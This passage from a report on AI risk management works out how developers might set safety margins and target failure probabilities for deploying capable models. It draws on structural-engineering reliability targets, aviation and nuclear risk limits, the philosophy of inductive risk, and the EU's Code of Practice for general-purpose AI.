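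Köhler explains in *Target Reliability II* how the table was calculated. The calculation assumes a coefficient of variation of 15 percent for strength and 30 percent for load. It compares the cost of failing and rebuilding with the yearly cost of safety, which is the price of the safety measure times the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which structures become obsolete. At 3 percent interest and 2 percent obsolescence, a $100 measure costs $5 a year. Developers often replace an AI model within a year or two, so nearly the whole cost of its margin falls on a short period of use. For structures with a short service life, JCSS accordingly lets engineers lower the target by half a class or a full class. That reasoning suits a model that the developer can switch off, but not one whose files it has published, since people can keep misusing those files long after the model has stopped earning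 money.

JCSS recommends higher reliability where a part would collapse without enough warning for people to act, and where a structure could fail in several equally important ways. The table leaves out failures from human error, which JCSS expects quality assurance to control.

### Why more uncertainty can mean a looser target

JCSS also advises a lower reliability class when the coefficient of variation of load or strength exceeds 40 percent, because high reliability is then prohibitively expensive. If both coefficients are below 10 percent, it advises a higher class, because the extra safety costs very little.

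For any target that a developer would seriously consider, more scatter (a larger σ) means both a wider margin and a higher accepted failure probability. A larger σ makes each unit of β cost more but leaves H unchanged, so the β that minimizes total cost is lower. The margin, b + βσ, still grows because σ rises proportionally faster than β falls. Differentiating σ√(2 ln(H/(cσ√(2π)))) shows that this holds until β has dropped to 1, where the failure probability is 16 percent.

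The effect is much larger when the developer replaces the normal curve with the Student t distribution for five past errors. With the same $10 million and $38 billion, the cheapest margin rises from 2.15 to 4.76 doublings, and the failure probability rises from about 1 in 43,000 to about 1 in 3,500. β falls from 4.07 to 3.45, a drop about as large as some of the steps between classes in JCSS's table.

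A developer could abuse this result by claiming the looser target when its scatter is large only because it never kept a log of forecasts or tested its models properly. It could reduce that scatter fairly cheaply, so the argument that high reliability costs too much doesn't apply. The looser target is reasonable only for uncertainty that is expensive to remove.

The table also doesn't cover the worst cases. If the ratio of total cost to construction cost exceeds 10 and the loss is also large in absolute terms, JCSS calls the consequences extreme and recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that nobody should build the structure. A model that cost $1 billion to develop, with an H of $38 billion, would have a ratio of 39, so its developer couldn't justify a β of 4.7 on the grounds that it is the strictest value in the table.

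The formula for β* can't show that a developer shouldn't deploy, because it only gives the cheapest way to deploy. To include the option of not deploying, the developer has to compare the benefit of deployment with the lowest expected total cost. With five past errors, that total is about $58 million, including $48 million for the margin and $11 million in expected loss. If the benefit is smaller than the total, deployment isn't worthwhile even with the best margin.

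### The Life Quality Index

Minimising cost doesn't guarantee that people are reasonably safe. Nielsen, Fischer and Barnardo-Viljoen (2013) make this objection to the JCSS targets, which come from monetary optimisation, in *Deriving target reliabilities from the LQI*. They propose a minimum reliability based on the Life Quality Index (LQI), an indicator of how much a society is willing and able to invest in saving lives. The index combines national income per person, life expectancy and the ratio of leisure to working time.

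Sykora, Holicky and colleagues (2018), in *Human Safety Criteria for Risk-Based Structural Design*, explain the version in the international standard ISO 2394. The designer has to keep adding safety until

reduction in yearly failure probability per unit of safety ≤ C(γ + ω) / (W × N)

C is the cost of one more unit of safety, γ the interest rate, ω the rate of obsolescence, N the expected number of deaths in a failure and W the amount society is willing to pay to save one life. In the example, W is 5.1 million Swiss francs and N is 10, so the expected deaths in one failure are valued at 51 million francs. C is 32,000 francs, which comes to 1,600 a year at 3 percent interest and 2 percent obsolescence. Dividing 1,600 by 51 million gives about 3 in 100,000. The designer must add another unit of safety as long as it lowers the yearly probability of failure by more than that. The standard's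 corresponding minimum β is 4.2.

The minimum β is lower where saving lives costs more. *Target Reliability Levels in Present Standards* (Holický, Marková and Sýkora, 2014) lists yearly values of 4.2, 3.7 and 3.1 for small, medium and large life-saving costs. The designer also calculates the economic optimum and uses the higher β. This can change a design. Sykora and colleagues describe a bridge over a railway line, with piers close enough to the track for a derailed train to hit. The pier position that was best for the owner failed the LQI criterion at every train speed they considered, so the designer would have to move the piers further from the track or make some other change.

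W is the amount a society can invest to lower the death rate, not compensation for killing someone. Many people object to putting a price on lives, and JCSS admits that the optimal reliability becomes controversial when deaths are an important part of the loss. It suggests calculating the cost per life saved and keeping it comparable to that of similar systems. Köhler agrees that a society's preferences about safety can't depend on a business venture's profit, but points out that extra reliability still costs money. Money spent on a very expensive precaution in one place can't prevent deaths elsewhere.

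That answers the charge of selling lives, but not an objection about fairness that Sykora and colleagues also mention. The LQI is based on the total number of deaths, so it could accept a design that puts a few people in much greater danger than everyone else. A separate limit on each person's risk, often 1 in a million per year, addresses this. Sykora and colleagues also warn that the LQI depends on many uncertain inputs. The exact value of W has little effect on the margin, at least with normally distributed errors. If W doubles, the minimum from the β* formula rises from 4.2 to 4.36, which adds 0.06 doublings of margin with the scatter in the running example.

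The LQI may also be too lenient. According to *Target reliabilities for key members in building structures*, it can allow higher risks to life than current design practice does. For members whose failure could kill many people, the paper instead relies on precedent, inferring targets from the risks implicit in existing European codes.

### Targets taken from other industries

According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, most regulators seem to have set their limits by reviewing and copying those of other industries, and few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. A copied limit is meaningless without its unit of exposure, which is the period, activity or group of people the probability applies to.

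| Precedent | Event | Limit | Unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | One particular catastrophic failure condition | 1 in 1 billion | Average flight-hour |
| UK nuclear, individual risk | Death of a person off the site | 1 in 10,000 (upper), 1 in 1 million (lower) | Year, all accidents at the site |
| UK nuclear, societal risk | 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 (upper), 1 in 10 million (lower) | Year, all accidents at the site |
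| JCSS, usual case | Failure of one structure | 1 in 100,000 | Year |

The aviation figure and its history come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide by the US Federal Aviation Administration. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours and that the aircraft's systems caused 10 percent of them. They concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight-hours. Checking the total risk from every possible hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, one per billion flight-hours.

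The 10⁻⁹ limit is therefore an old accident rate divided by 10 and then by 100. The FAA stresses that it is not a goal for accidents, and that meeting it isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can occur. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is. The limit also looks stricter than it is because it applies per flight hour. If an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year and has 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, its chance of a catastrophe is about 1 in 3,300 a year. With a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations, an AI service that handled a billion conversations a day could average one catastrophe a day.

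The nuclear figures come from *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), which Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote for its inspectors. The risk from a new facility should be no higher than the upper level. Below the lower level, inspectors need not ask for improvements, although the operator must still make any that are reasonably practicable. Between the two levels, the operator must reduce the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The operator may use a cost-benefit analysis to help show that it has done enough, but may not rely on that analysis alone.

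ONR also tells inspectors not to get drawn into arguing over small changes to a calculation that would bring a plant just under a target. Changing the estimate slightly doesn't make an unsafe plant safe. ONR is equally wary of averaging a short period of high risk over a whole year, and won't accept short duration as the only justification for the risk. By the same standard, an AI developer couldn't justify exposing the public to a dangerous model for a month solely because the exposure was brief.

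A reliability target also depends on the period it covers. Holický and colleagues explain that the European standard EN 1990 recommends a β of 4.7 for one year or 3.8 for fifty years for ordinary homes and offices. These are the same level of safety if each year's chance of failure is independent, because fifty small chances add up. But if failure depends on something that stays the same, such as the strength of the foundations, surviving the first year makes later failure less likely, and the fifty-year probability is close to that for one year. An AI model is more like the foundations because whether it is over its limit is already settled on the first day, so a second year adds little chance of failure unless people find better ways to use the model. The harm from a model that is over the limit can still build up every year.

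Precedents also vary widely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a survey that found acceptable levels for accidents with 1,000 deaths ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year across industries and countries. The looser figure applies to the transport of dangerous substances in Britain and the stricter one to Swiss tunnels and fixed installations. *Responsible Scaling*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reviews such limits for events with at least 1,000 deaths, which was Anthropic's policy definition of a catastrophic risk. It finds maximum tolerances between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion per year, and "broadly acceptable" levels about a hundred times lower. A developer that is free to choose any level in this range can justify almost any target.

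### From accepted harm to an accepted failure probability

All these precedents limit crashes, collapses or deaths. A margin controls something else, the chance that a model exceeds its capability limit. To get from one to the other, a developer can use

accepted probability of exceeding the limit = accepted probability of harm / probability of harm once the limit is exceeded

For example, suppose a developer will accept a 1-in-a-million chance per year that its model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. It estimates that a model above the limit would cause such an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year. It can then accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding the limit. This requires a margin of 3.59 doublings if the margin is calculated from five past prediction errors.

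An error in the estimate of harm once the limit is exceeded passes straight through. If the true value is 1 in 100, the developer's actual chance of causing the event is 1 in 100,000, ten times what it meant to accept. The table shows the target it should have used for each value:

| Yearly probability of harm once the limit is exceeded | Accepted failure probability | Margin with five past errors (doublings) |
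|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 2.16 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.59 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 6.03 |

Nobody has measured this probability for any dangerous capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends a risk model that traces the steps from a capability to the harm, but warns that past incidents provide little data. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about potential attackers. One suggestion is to split a biological attack into stages, such as getting the idea, acquiring the material and releasing it, and to have different people estimate the probability of each stage, which makes the result harder to steer. But errors in the estimates multiply, so if five estimates are each too low by a factor of two, their product is too low by a factor of 32.

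An average over models just above the limit would also be too low. If b and σ are known exactly and the target is 1 in 1,000, a model that exceeds the limit does so by about 0.1 doublings on average. If b and σ are estimated from five past errors, the average excess is about one doubling, because most failures then occur when the forecasts were much less accurate than those five errors suggested. A developer with a short record should therefore ask what a model twice as capable as the limit would do.

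The conversion also treats harm from models below the limit as zero, although safeguards only keep that risk acceptable. If the yearly probability of harm is r below the limit and q above it, and the developer accepts a total of A, then

accepted failure probability = (A − r)/(q − r)

In the example, if a model below the limit already has a 0.4-in-a-million chance of causing the event, the accepted failure probability drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,700. The accepted total also has to be divided among the models it covers. If it covers ten models from several companies instead of one, each model gets a tenth of it, and the margin rises from 3.59 to 6.03 doublings. The British regulators similarly divided one accident rate among 100 conditions.

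Aviation has a precedent for splitting the probability of a catastrophe into two factors. The FAA describes a catastrophe that happens when one part fails while another already has a hidden fault. The hidden fault is present with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other part fails once in a million flight-hours, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 in a billion per flight-hour. If the other part fails ten times as often, the hidden fault has to be ten times rarer to keep that probability the same. An AI developer has the same choice between a wider margin and precautions that still work after the limit has been crossed, such as monitoring users and cutting off access quickly. But if the developer already assumed those precautions when it set the limit, it can't count them again to lower the probability of harm above the limit.

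The accepted harm also needs a baseline. For dangers that existed before the model, such as cyberattacks, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* usually favors limiting how much the model increases the risk. It recommends measuring that increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. If the baseline includes the models that competitors are expected to release, every company can claim its own model adds little risk, and all of them may take more risk as a result.

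### When the loss has no limit or falls on outsiders

The β* formula needs a finite H. Engineers often describe large accidents with a line that limits the yearly frequency F of accidents with more than N deaths:

F ≤ a × N^(−k)

where a is the limit for accidents with one death or more. Sykora and colleagues reject any k below 1 because the expected loss is then infinite. In practice, the number of deaths has a maximum, but the answer then depends on where the analyst puts it. With k = 0.5, raising the maximum from 1,000 deaths to 8 billion multiplies the expected number of deaths by almost 3,000. An analyst who leaves out the worst cases because they are speculative has left out nearly all of the expected loss.

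If H is infinite, every margin has an infinite expected cost, so the formula can't be used to choose between them. A finite H can also require an impractically wide margin, and it does so at lower values than the normal curve suggests. In the base case, a hundredfold larger loss added 0.38 doublings to the margin. With five past errors, the same increase raises the margin with the lowest expected cost from 4.76 to 11.2 doublings, and 11.2 doublings is a factor of more than 2,000 in task length. A developer that could deploy only models that far below its limit would have nothing useful to sell, and the assumption that each doubling costs $10 million would have failed long before that point. JCSS suggests that in this situation the answer may be not to build.

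People outside the calculation are a problem even when H is modest. Suppose a failure would cost society $38 billion on average, but the developer would lose only $380 million in fines and lost business. With b and σ known exactly, the developer's own optimum is a β of 2.72 instead of 4.07:

| | Developer counts only its own loss | Developer counts everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Margin (doublings) | 1.63 | 2.15 |
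| Failure probability | 1 in 300 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Cost of the margin | $16 million | $21 million |
| Expected loss to society | $126 million | $0.9 million |

The developer saves about $5 million on its margin and exposes everyone else to an extra $125 million of expected loss. Its arithmetic is correct, so a reviewer who checked only that would approve the result. Making the developer liable for the whole loss would correct this in principle, but a company can't pay more than it owns. A minimum β set from outside the company, like the LQI's minimum for the bridge over the railway, doesn't depend on what the company could pay.

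## The value judgements in choosing a target reliability

Even a minimum β set by a regulator depends on someone's view of how bad a failure would be. Philosophers of science have argued since the late 1940s about whether such views belong in scientific work or only in the decisions people make with its results. The answer affects which parts of a margin calculation a developer can leave to its technical staff and which need approval from someone who is accountable for the consequences.

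### Accepting that a model is below its limit

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premises that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and that no evidence verifies a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and the strength needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. A factory needs much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had thought about the problem that way at all.

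The philosopher Carl Hempel later gave the name "inductive risk" to the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. For an AI developer, the hypothesis is that a model is below its capability limit. Wrongly accepting it releases a dangerous model, and wrongly rejecting it withholds a useful one. Let D be the loss from releasing a model above the limit, W the loss from withholding a model below it, and p the probability that the model is above. Releasing has the lower expected loss if

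p × D < (1 − p) × W

so the highest acceptable p is W/(W + D). If D is 99 times W, the developer can accept a failure probability of 1 in 100, and if D is 999 times W, it can accept 1 in 1,000. With the five past errors in the running example, these targets require margins of 2.16 and 3.59 doublings. Two developers could agree about every forecast error and every formula and still end up 1.4 doublings apart, because they disagree about how much worse one mistake is than the other.

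A strict target also means that developers will very often withhold safe models. Suppose the safeguards are good enough for 16-hour tasks and the developer predicts a task length of 3 hours for its next model. The predictive distribution gives a 0.6 percent chance that the model exceeds the 16-hour limit. A developer with a 1-in-1,000 target would withhold the model, even though it has a 99.4 percent chance of being below the limit. That makes sense only if releasing a dangerous model is at least 165 times as bad as withholding a safe one. Many people would say it is far worse than that, but a forecast record can't establish how much worse it is.

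### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same argument. He held that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should only assign probabilities and leave the decisions to others. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate a child needs more confidence in the batch than a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the answer can be wrong for one of them, and applying the doctor's standard to everyone could rule out a batch that is safe enough for the vet. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the batch is safe, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own standard.

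An AI developer also uses one forecast for several decisions. It might accept a 0.6 percent failure probability for a release to a few hundred vetted customers whose access it can cut off, but not for publishing the model's files. If the safety team reported only that the model was below the limit, the board could not see this difference. Jeffrey's division of labour also prevents undisclosed caution from accumulating, because forecasters no longer have a reason to make their figures more cautious when the stakes are high.

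Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting this hypothesis requires a value judgement, just as accepting any other hypothesis does. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account bears no resemblance to ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without adding a degree of confirmation.

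The margin calculation illustrates the regress. The figure of 0.6 percent assumes that forecast errors are normal and independent. The safety team could attach a probability to that assumption, but it would need further assumptions to get one. At some point the team has to stop checking and write down a number, and it should presumably check for longer when a mistake would be worse. Jeffrey's advice is still useful despite this objection, because a board can do much more with "0.6 percent, assuming normal errors" than with "safe". But the team makes a value judgement of its own when it decides how long to keep checking.

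Philosophers still disagree about this. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, renews the defence of Jeffrey and sees a tension between the ethics of science and letting values into science through inductive risk. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, examines value freedom as an ideal that asks scientists to avoid significant value judgements "as much as possible". A safety team could follow this ideal even if it can't avoid every value judgement.

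### Judgements inside the calculation

Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists take inductive risks before they accept or reject a theory. They can be wrong when they choose a method, decide whether data are sound, or interpret a result. The people who later use the findings never see most of these choices, so only the scientists can weigh the consequences of an error.

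She illustrates this with studies of whether dioxins, a group of widespread pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some unexposed animals develop cancer too, so researchers have to decide how large a difference between the groups counts as an effect. A stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. To reduce both kinds of error, researchers need a better experiment, for example one with more animals. Similarly, an AI developer with a longer forecast record can narrow its margin and withhold fewer safe models without accepting a higher failure probability.

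Choices of this kind change the margin in the running example considerably, even though the target stays at 1 in 1,000:

| Choice | Less cautious option | More cautious option |
|---|---|---|
| A doubtful sixth error of 1.8 doublings | Leave it out: 3.59 | Keep it: 4.60 |
| A prior meant to be neutral | Proportional to 1/σ³: 2.80 | Proportional to 1/σ²: 3.59 |
| A bound on the uncertainty about b and σ | 95 percent confidence: 3.45 | 99 percent confidence: 5.03 |

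The sixth error might be doubtful because some test answers may have leaked into the model's training data. If the developer leaves the error out and it was real, the failure probability is 0.38 percent, almost four times the target. If the developer keeps it and it was an artefact, the failure probability is about 0.03 percent, but the developer can deploy only models half as capable as its evidence would allow. The developer can investigate how likely a leak was, but that won't settle which mistake is worse, so Douglas's argument applies in full.

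The choice of prior is harder to call a value judgement, since both priors in the table are supposed to add almost no information. But for a model predicted to be 2.80 doublings below the limit, one prior gives a failure probability of 0.1 percent and the other 0.3 percent, and the five errors don't favour either. Jeffrey comes close to conceding the point in a footnote. In Rudolf Carnap's theory, logic determines how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, but somebody first has to choose the function that measures confirmation, and Carnap described that choice as a practical decision.

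Jeffrey also discusses the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He considers it far too pessimistic as a general rule, because it treats nature as an opponent who knows what the decision-maker fears. He allows that maximum caution might be right for some decisions, but says nobody has explained which. Minimax can't set a safety margin, because the true σ could be arbitrarily large, so every margin fails in the worst case. To get a bound, a developer has to disregard some possibilities, and going from 95 to 99 percent confidence adds 1.58 doublings. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels.

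Douglas agrees with Hempel that a value judgement is never evidence for or against a hypothesis, and can only affect how much evidence to require. A developer may therefore choose the more cautious prior because a dangerous release would be terrible, but may not choose the less cautious one to meet a launch date. An outsider who sees only the chosen prior can't tell why the developer chose it, so the developer has good reason to write down its choices before it knows which models they would hold back.

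### Hedged reports

The developer could also calculate the margin under every combination of these choices and report all the results. Betz (2013) recommends something similar in *In defence of the value free ideal*, arguing that scientists can systematically avoid value-laden decisions by making uncertainties explicit and wording their findings carefully. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). For the model predicted to be 2.80 doublings below the limit, a safety team might write: "If forecast errors are normal and independent, the failure probability is 0.1 or 0.3 percent, depending on the prior. We don't know how likely those assumptions are to hold." Hardly anyone could dispute this statement, so the team takes almost no inductive risk by making it.

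*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, objects that the IPCC doesn't avoid the need to "translate" claims. The same problem would arise at an AI company. The board has to say yes or no, so somebody will turn the hedged sentence into "about 1 in 1,000" or "too uncertain to release", and that person makes the judgement that the team avoided. If whoever prepares the slides does this, hedging has made matters worse. The hedged version works best when the people who approve the release read it themselves and have time to ask about the assumptions. For everyone else, the team should add the single figure it would use and list the choices behind it. This is close to Rudner's remedy, since he thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make and those they might have made instead.

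Hedging doesn't help with dangers that nobody has thought to mention. This is partly why Doorn and Hansson would keep a safety factor alongside the probabilities. An AI developer could follow their advice by using the calculated margin or a fixed minimum factor, whichever is larger. With twenty past errors and a 1 percent target, the calculated margin is 1.59 doublings, a factor of 3 in task length. A minimum factor of 4 would raise the margin to 2 doublings. According to the formula, this lowers the failure probability to about 0.1 percent, but the developer shouldn't claim that figure, because it added the extra 0.41 doublings to cover what the formula leaves out. The minimum factor is also a value judgement, though one that everybody can see, and its weakness is that nobody can show that 4 is better than 3 or 6.

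### The case for and against risk thresholds

A company can also state in advance how much harm it will accept and at what probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues for such limits. They refer directly to harm to society, whereas a capability that turns out to be harmless may trigger a capability threshold. They let a company hold the risks from hacking and biological weapons to the same standard, such as expected deaths, although the paper admits that risk estimates alone would be enough to do this. Setting the limit beforehand also commits the company to acting on its estimates, because it can't decide after seeing one that the risk was acceptable all along. And a regulator that sets a limit on risk can let companies find the cheapest way to meet it, instead of prescribing safety measures that may soon be out of date.

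The main argument against risk thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, because there have been few incidents and people poorly understand why AI systems fail. Another is that AI, like electricity, has countless uses that a developer cannot foresee or fairly be held responsible for. The paper replies that tort and criminal law face the same problem and handle it by limiting which consequences count. It suggests that a risk threshold is most justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held responsible.

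Risk thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. This partly cancels the benefit of setting the limit in advance, because a company can still adjust the estimate. In the running example, a developer with a limit of 0.2 percent could pass or fail the same model by switching between two priors that are both meant to be neutral. Regulators can check the estimates or require outside assessors, but the checks would have to cover choices as technical as which prior to use.

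The last objection is that people disagree deeply about the value of a life, about future generations and the environment, and about how cautious to be. The paper convincingly answers that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model, so refusing to state a limit doesn't avoid them.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. For now, risk thresholds should inform these decisions without determining them. If a risk estimate exceeds the threshold, for example, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more thorough tests. It might also leave a capability threshold unchanged despite a high risk estimate, because the capability has large benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. That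 flexibility is sensible while the estimates are poor. But a company could use it to set aside any estimate it dislikes, so it should at least have to give its reasons in writing.

### Three trade-offs

Whoever sets the limit has to make three trade-offs that the paper calls normative. The most basic is how to weigh harms against benefits. Maritime regulators used company revenue to measure aviation's benefit, calculated the revenue per death, and applied the same ratio to shipping. This would work badly for AI, because much of the value of a scientific breakthrough may never appear in company revenue. It is also unclear how to weigh faster science against, say, more discrimination.

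A regulator can also set a looser limit where precautions are expensive, as in the cost formula for β. Or it can fix an upper limit that applies regardless of cost, and consider cost only below that limit, as British nuclear inspectors do.

The treatment of uncertainty brings back inductive risk. A strict limit blocks more activities that are in fact safe, and a loose one permits more that are dangerous. The paper thinks it prudent to leave a larger margin where the harm is greater and harder to reverse, and some regulators are also stricter about large accidents than the number of deaths alone would justify. The Dutch limit for nuclear plants is

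10⁻⁵/N² per year for accidents with 10 × N deaths

which allows 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. If the regulator cared only about expected deaths, it would divide by N instead and allow 1 in 10 million for 1,000 deaths. Suppose that a model above its limit has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing such an event. Ignoring the risk from models below the limit, a developer could accept a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 under the neutral rule, but only 1 in a million under the Dutch one. With five past errors, the margin rises from 6.0 to 17.9 doublings, and no useful model would pass. A regulator that adopted the Dutch rule for AI would in effect ban deployment until developers had better records or better ways of limiting the harm.

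The predictive distribution already includes uncertainty about b and σ, so a board that accepts a margin of 3.59 doublings and then demands a stricter target "because we only have five data points" counts that uncertainty twice. A better reason for a stricter target would be uncertainty that the distribution leaves out, such as whether the errors are independent.

### Who bears the risk

A limit on total harm doesn't determine who suffers it. Risk managers sometimes accept a new risk if they have reduced another by at least as much, a principle known as "globally at least equivalent". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes it among established practices. An AI company that followed it could offset a higher risk of biological attacks with better protection against fraud. The total risk might fall, but the people protected from fraud might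 not be the people who would die in an epidemic. Some rules take account of who is exposed. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are particularly vulnerable.

Consent can also make a risk acceptable, and is one criterion risk managers use instead of a numerical limit. Customers can agree to use a model that sometimes gives bad advice. But the people most at risk from a cyberattack on a power grid may never have used the model, and no developer could ask all of them. US nuclear regulators consider the population within 50 miles of a plant, but an AI model could cause harm anywhere in the world, including in countries whose governments have no influence over the developer.

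Future people can't consent at all, and the period a limit covers may leave them out. The paper notes that a limit on harm within 12 months would fit the business cycle but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A longer period requires deciding how much weight to give later deaths. If deaths were discounted by 3 percent a year, the interest rate in the structural examples, a death a century from now would count for about a nineteenth of a death today. Engineers use that rate to compare sums of money, and applying it to lives would require a separate moral argument.

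### Who should decide

Because most of the harm would fall on people other than the developers, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* concludes that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to set the limits on acceptable risk, and that companies should set them only until regulators do. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not airlines or manufacturers, decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen. AI developers, who know their models best, already make these decisions in practice, and EU rules let them propose their own criteria for acceptable risk.

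There is a stronger case for regulators setting the accepted level of harm than for their setting the rest of the calculation. A regulator can decide that a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of 1,000 deaths is the most a company may impose on the public. It is less able to judge whether a doubtful forecast error belongs in the record, because the developer has the test logs. But if the developer makes that choice alone, it partly controls how strict the regulator's limit is in practice. The regulator would need access to the excluded errors, or it could prescribe the prior and the calculation method for every company, much as the JCSS standardises distributions for engineers.

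Regulators and developers may not know what the public wants. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to let public input or panels of different interest groups inform the criteria, but find that methods for involving the people affected are still limited or little used.

A Japanese earthquake study shows how to derive a target reliability from what ordinary people want. Hirata and Ishikawa (2004), in *Probabilistic Evaluation of Desirable Target Seismic Level Derived from Requirements of Users*, surveyed 585 women in 1999 (208 students living around Tokyo and 377 women of all ages from across the country). Many thought a standard house should withstand an earthquake of intensity 5 on the Japanese scale, which is below the legal minimum. The researchers concluded that people couldn't directly state the safety they wanted, so they asked how much respondents would pay for their own house compared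 with the standard cost.

They converted each answer into a strength using data on real buildings, in which doubling strength raised construction cost by about 10 percent. They then calculated β by comparing that strength with the probable earthquakes where the respondent would build. The 271 usable answers gave an average β of 2.4 over fifty years, which they report as a failure probability of 0.9 percent. The European standard recommends 3.8 over fifty years for ordinary homes, although that value isn't specific to earthquakes.

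The respondents, however, chose only how much to pay, and the engineers derived the failure probability from that. On average, respondents wanted to pay 6 to 9 percent more than the standard cost, depending on which answers the researchers counted. For a wooden house, the conversion formula equates spending 9 percent more with more than doubling the strength, and the respondents probably did not know they were asking for that. The researchers also surveyed only women, because they wanted a uniform group and had found almost no difference between the sexes in earlier surveys.

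The method would be harder to use for AI. A person who pays for a stronger house gets the protection, whereas a wider safety margin for a model benefits everyone but the burden falls largely on its developer and customers. A survey would have to ask people what they would give up for more safety, such as how many months they would wait for a better medical assistant, and their answers might depend heavily on whether they expected to need one.

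The Japanese respondents also differed widely in the reliability they wanted. Their values of β had a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a respondent one standard deviation below the average accepted a failure probability of about 1 in 20, and one the same distance above it accepted about 1 in 1,000. House buyers can each choose the strength they want to pay for, but a widely used AI model has the same margin for everyone. A survey average therefore can't replace a decision by someone with the authority to impose a risk on people who would have refused it.

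## The margins that AI developers and regulators use

An AI developer that signs the EU's code of practice has to leave a safety margin, but it decides how wide to make it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind earlier set numerical margins in their own policies, but both have since replaced them with more flexible rules.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce those models' large-scale risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but developers can show that they obey the law by following the Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission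 could begin enforcing the rules on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so regulators have had little time to settle what the wording means in practice.

Under Measure 4.1, a developer sorts each major risk into tiers. The tiers have to be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one has to be a tier that the model hasn't reached. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that takes three kinds of uncertainty into account. Each corresponds to part of the margin calculation:

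| Source of uncertainty | Examples in the Code | Part of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| The risk itself | Capabilities improve after the assessment | Later improvement, u |
| The assessment | Weak elicitation, or the historical accuracy of similar assessments | Elicitation gap g, bias b and standard deviation σ |
| The safeguards | People circumvent or disable them | Uncertainty about the capability limit L |

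The "historical accuracy" of similar assessments is what a log of prediction errors records.

Measure 1.1 also requires the developer to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The forecast has a practical use under Measure 4.2, which requires a developer to act before going ahead if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon stop being acceptable.

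Before releasing a model, the developer also sends a report to the EU's AI Office. Under Measure 7.2, the report must explain why the risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins, and describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.3, the developer outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ in capability.

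None of these measures sets a numerical margin or a maximum acceptable failure probability. The developer defines the tiers and the criteria for acceptable risk, and it may express its risk estimates in words such as "moderate". A developer could report a margin of 3.59 doublings, based on five past errors and a target of 1 in 1,000, or it could report only that it had tested conservatively and left an appropriate buffer. The AI Office could ask for more detail in the second case, but the Code contains no figure for it to enforce.

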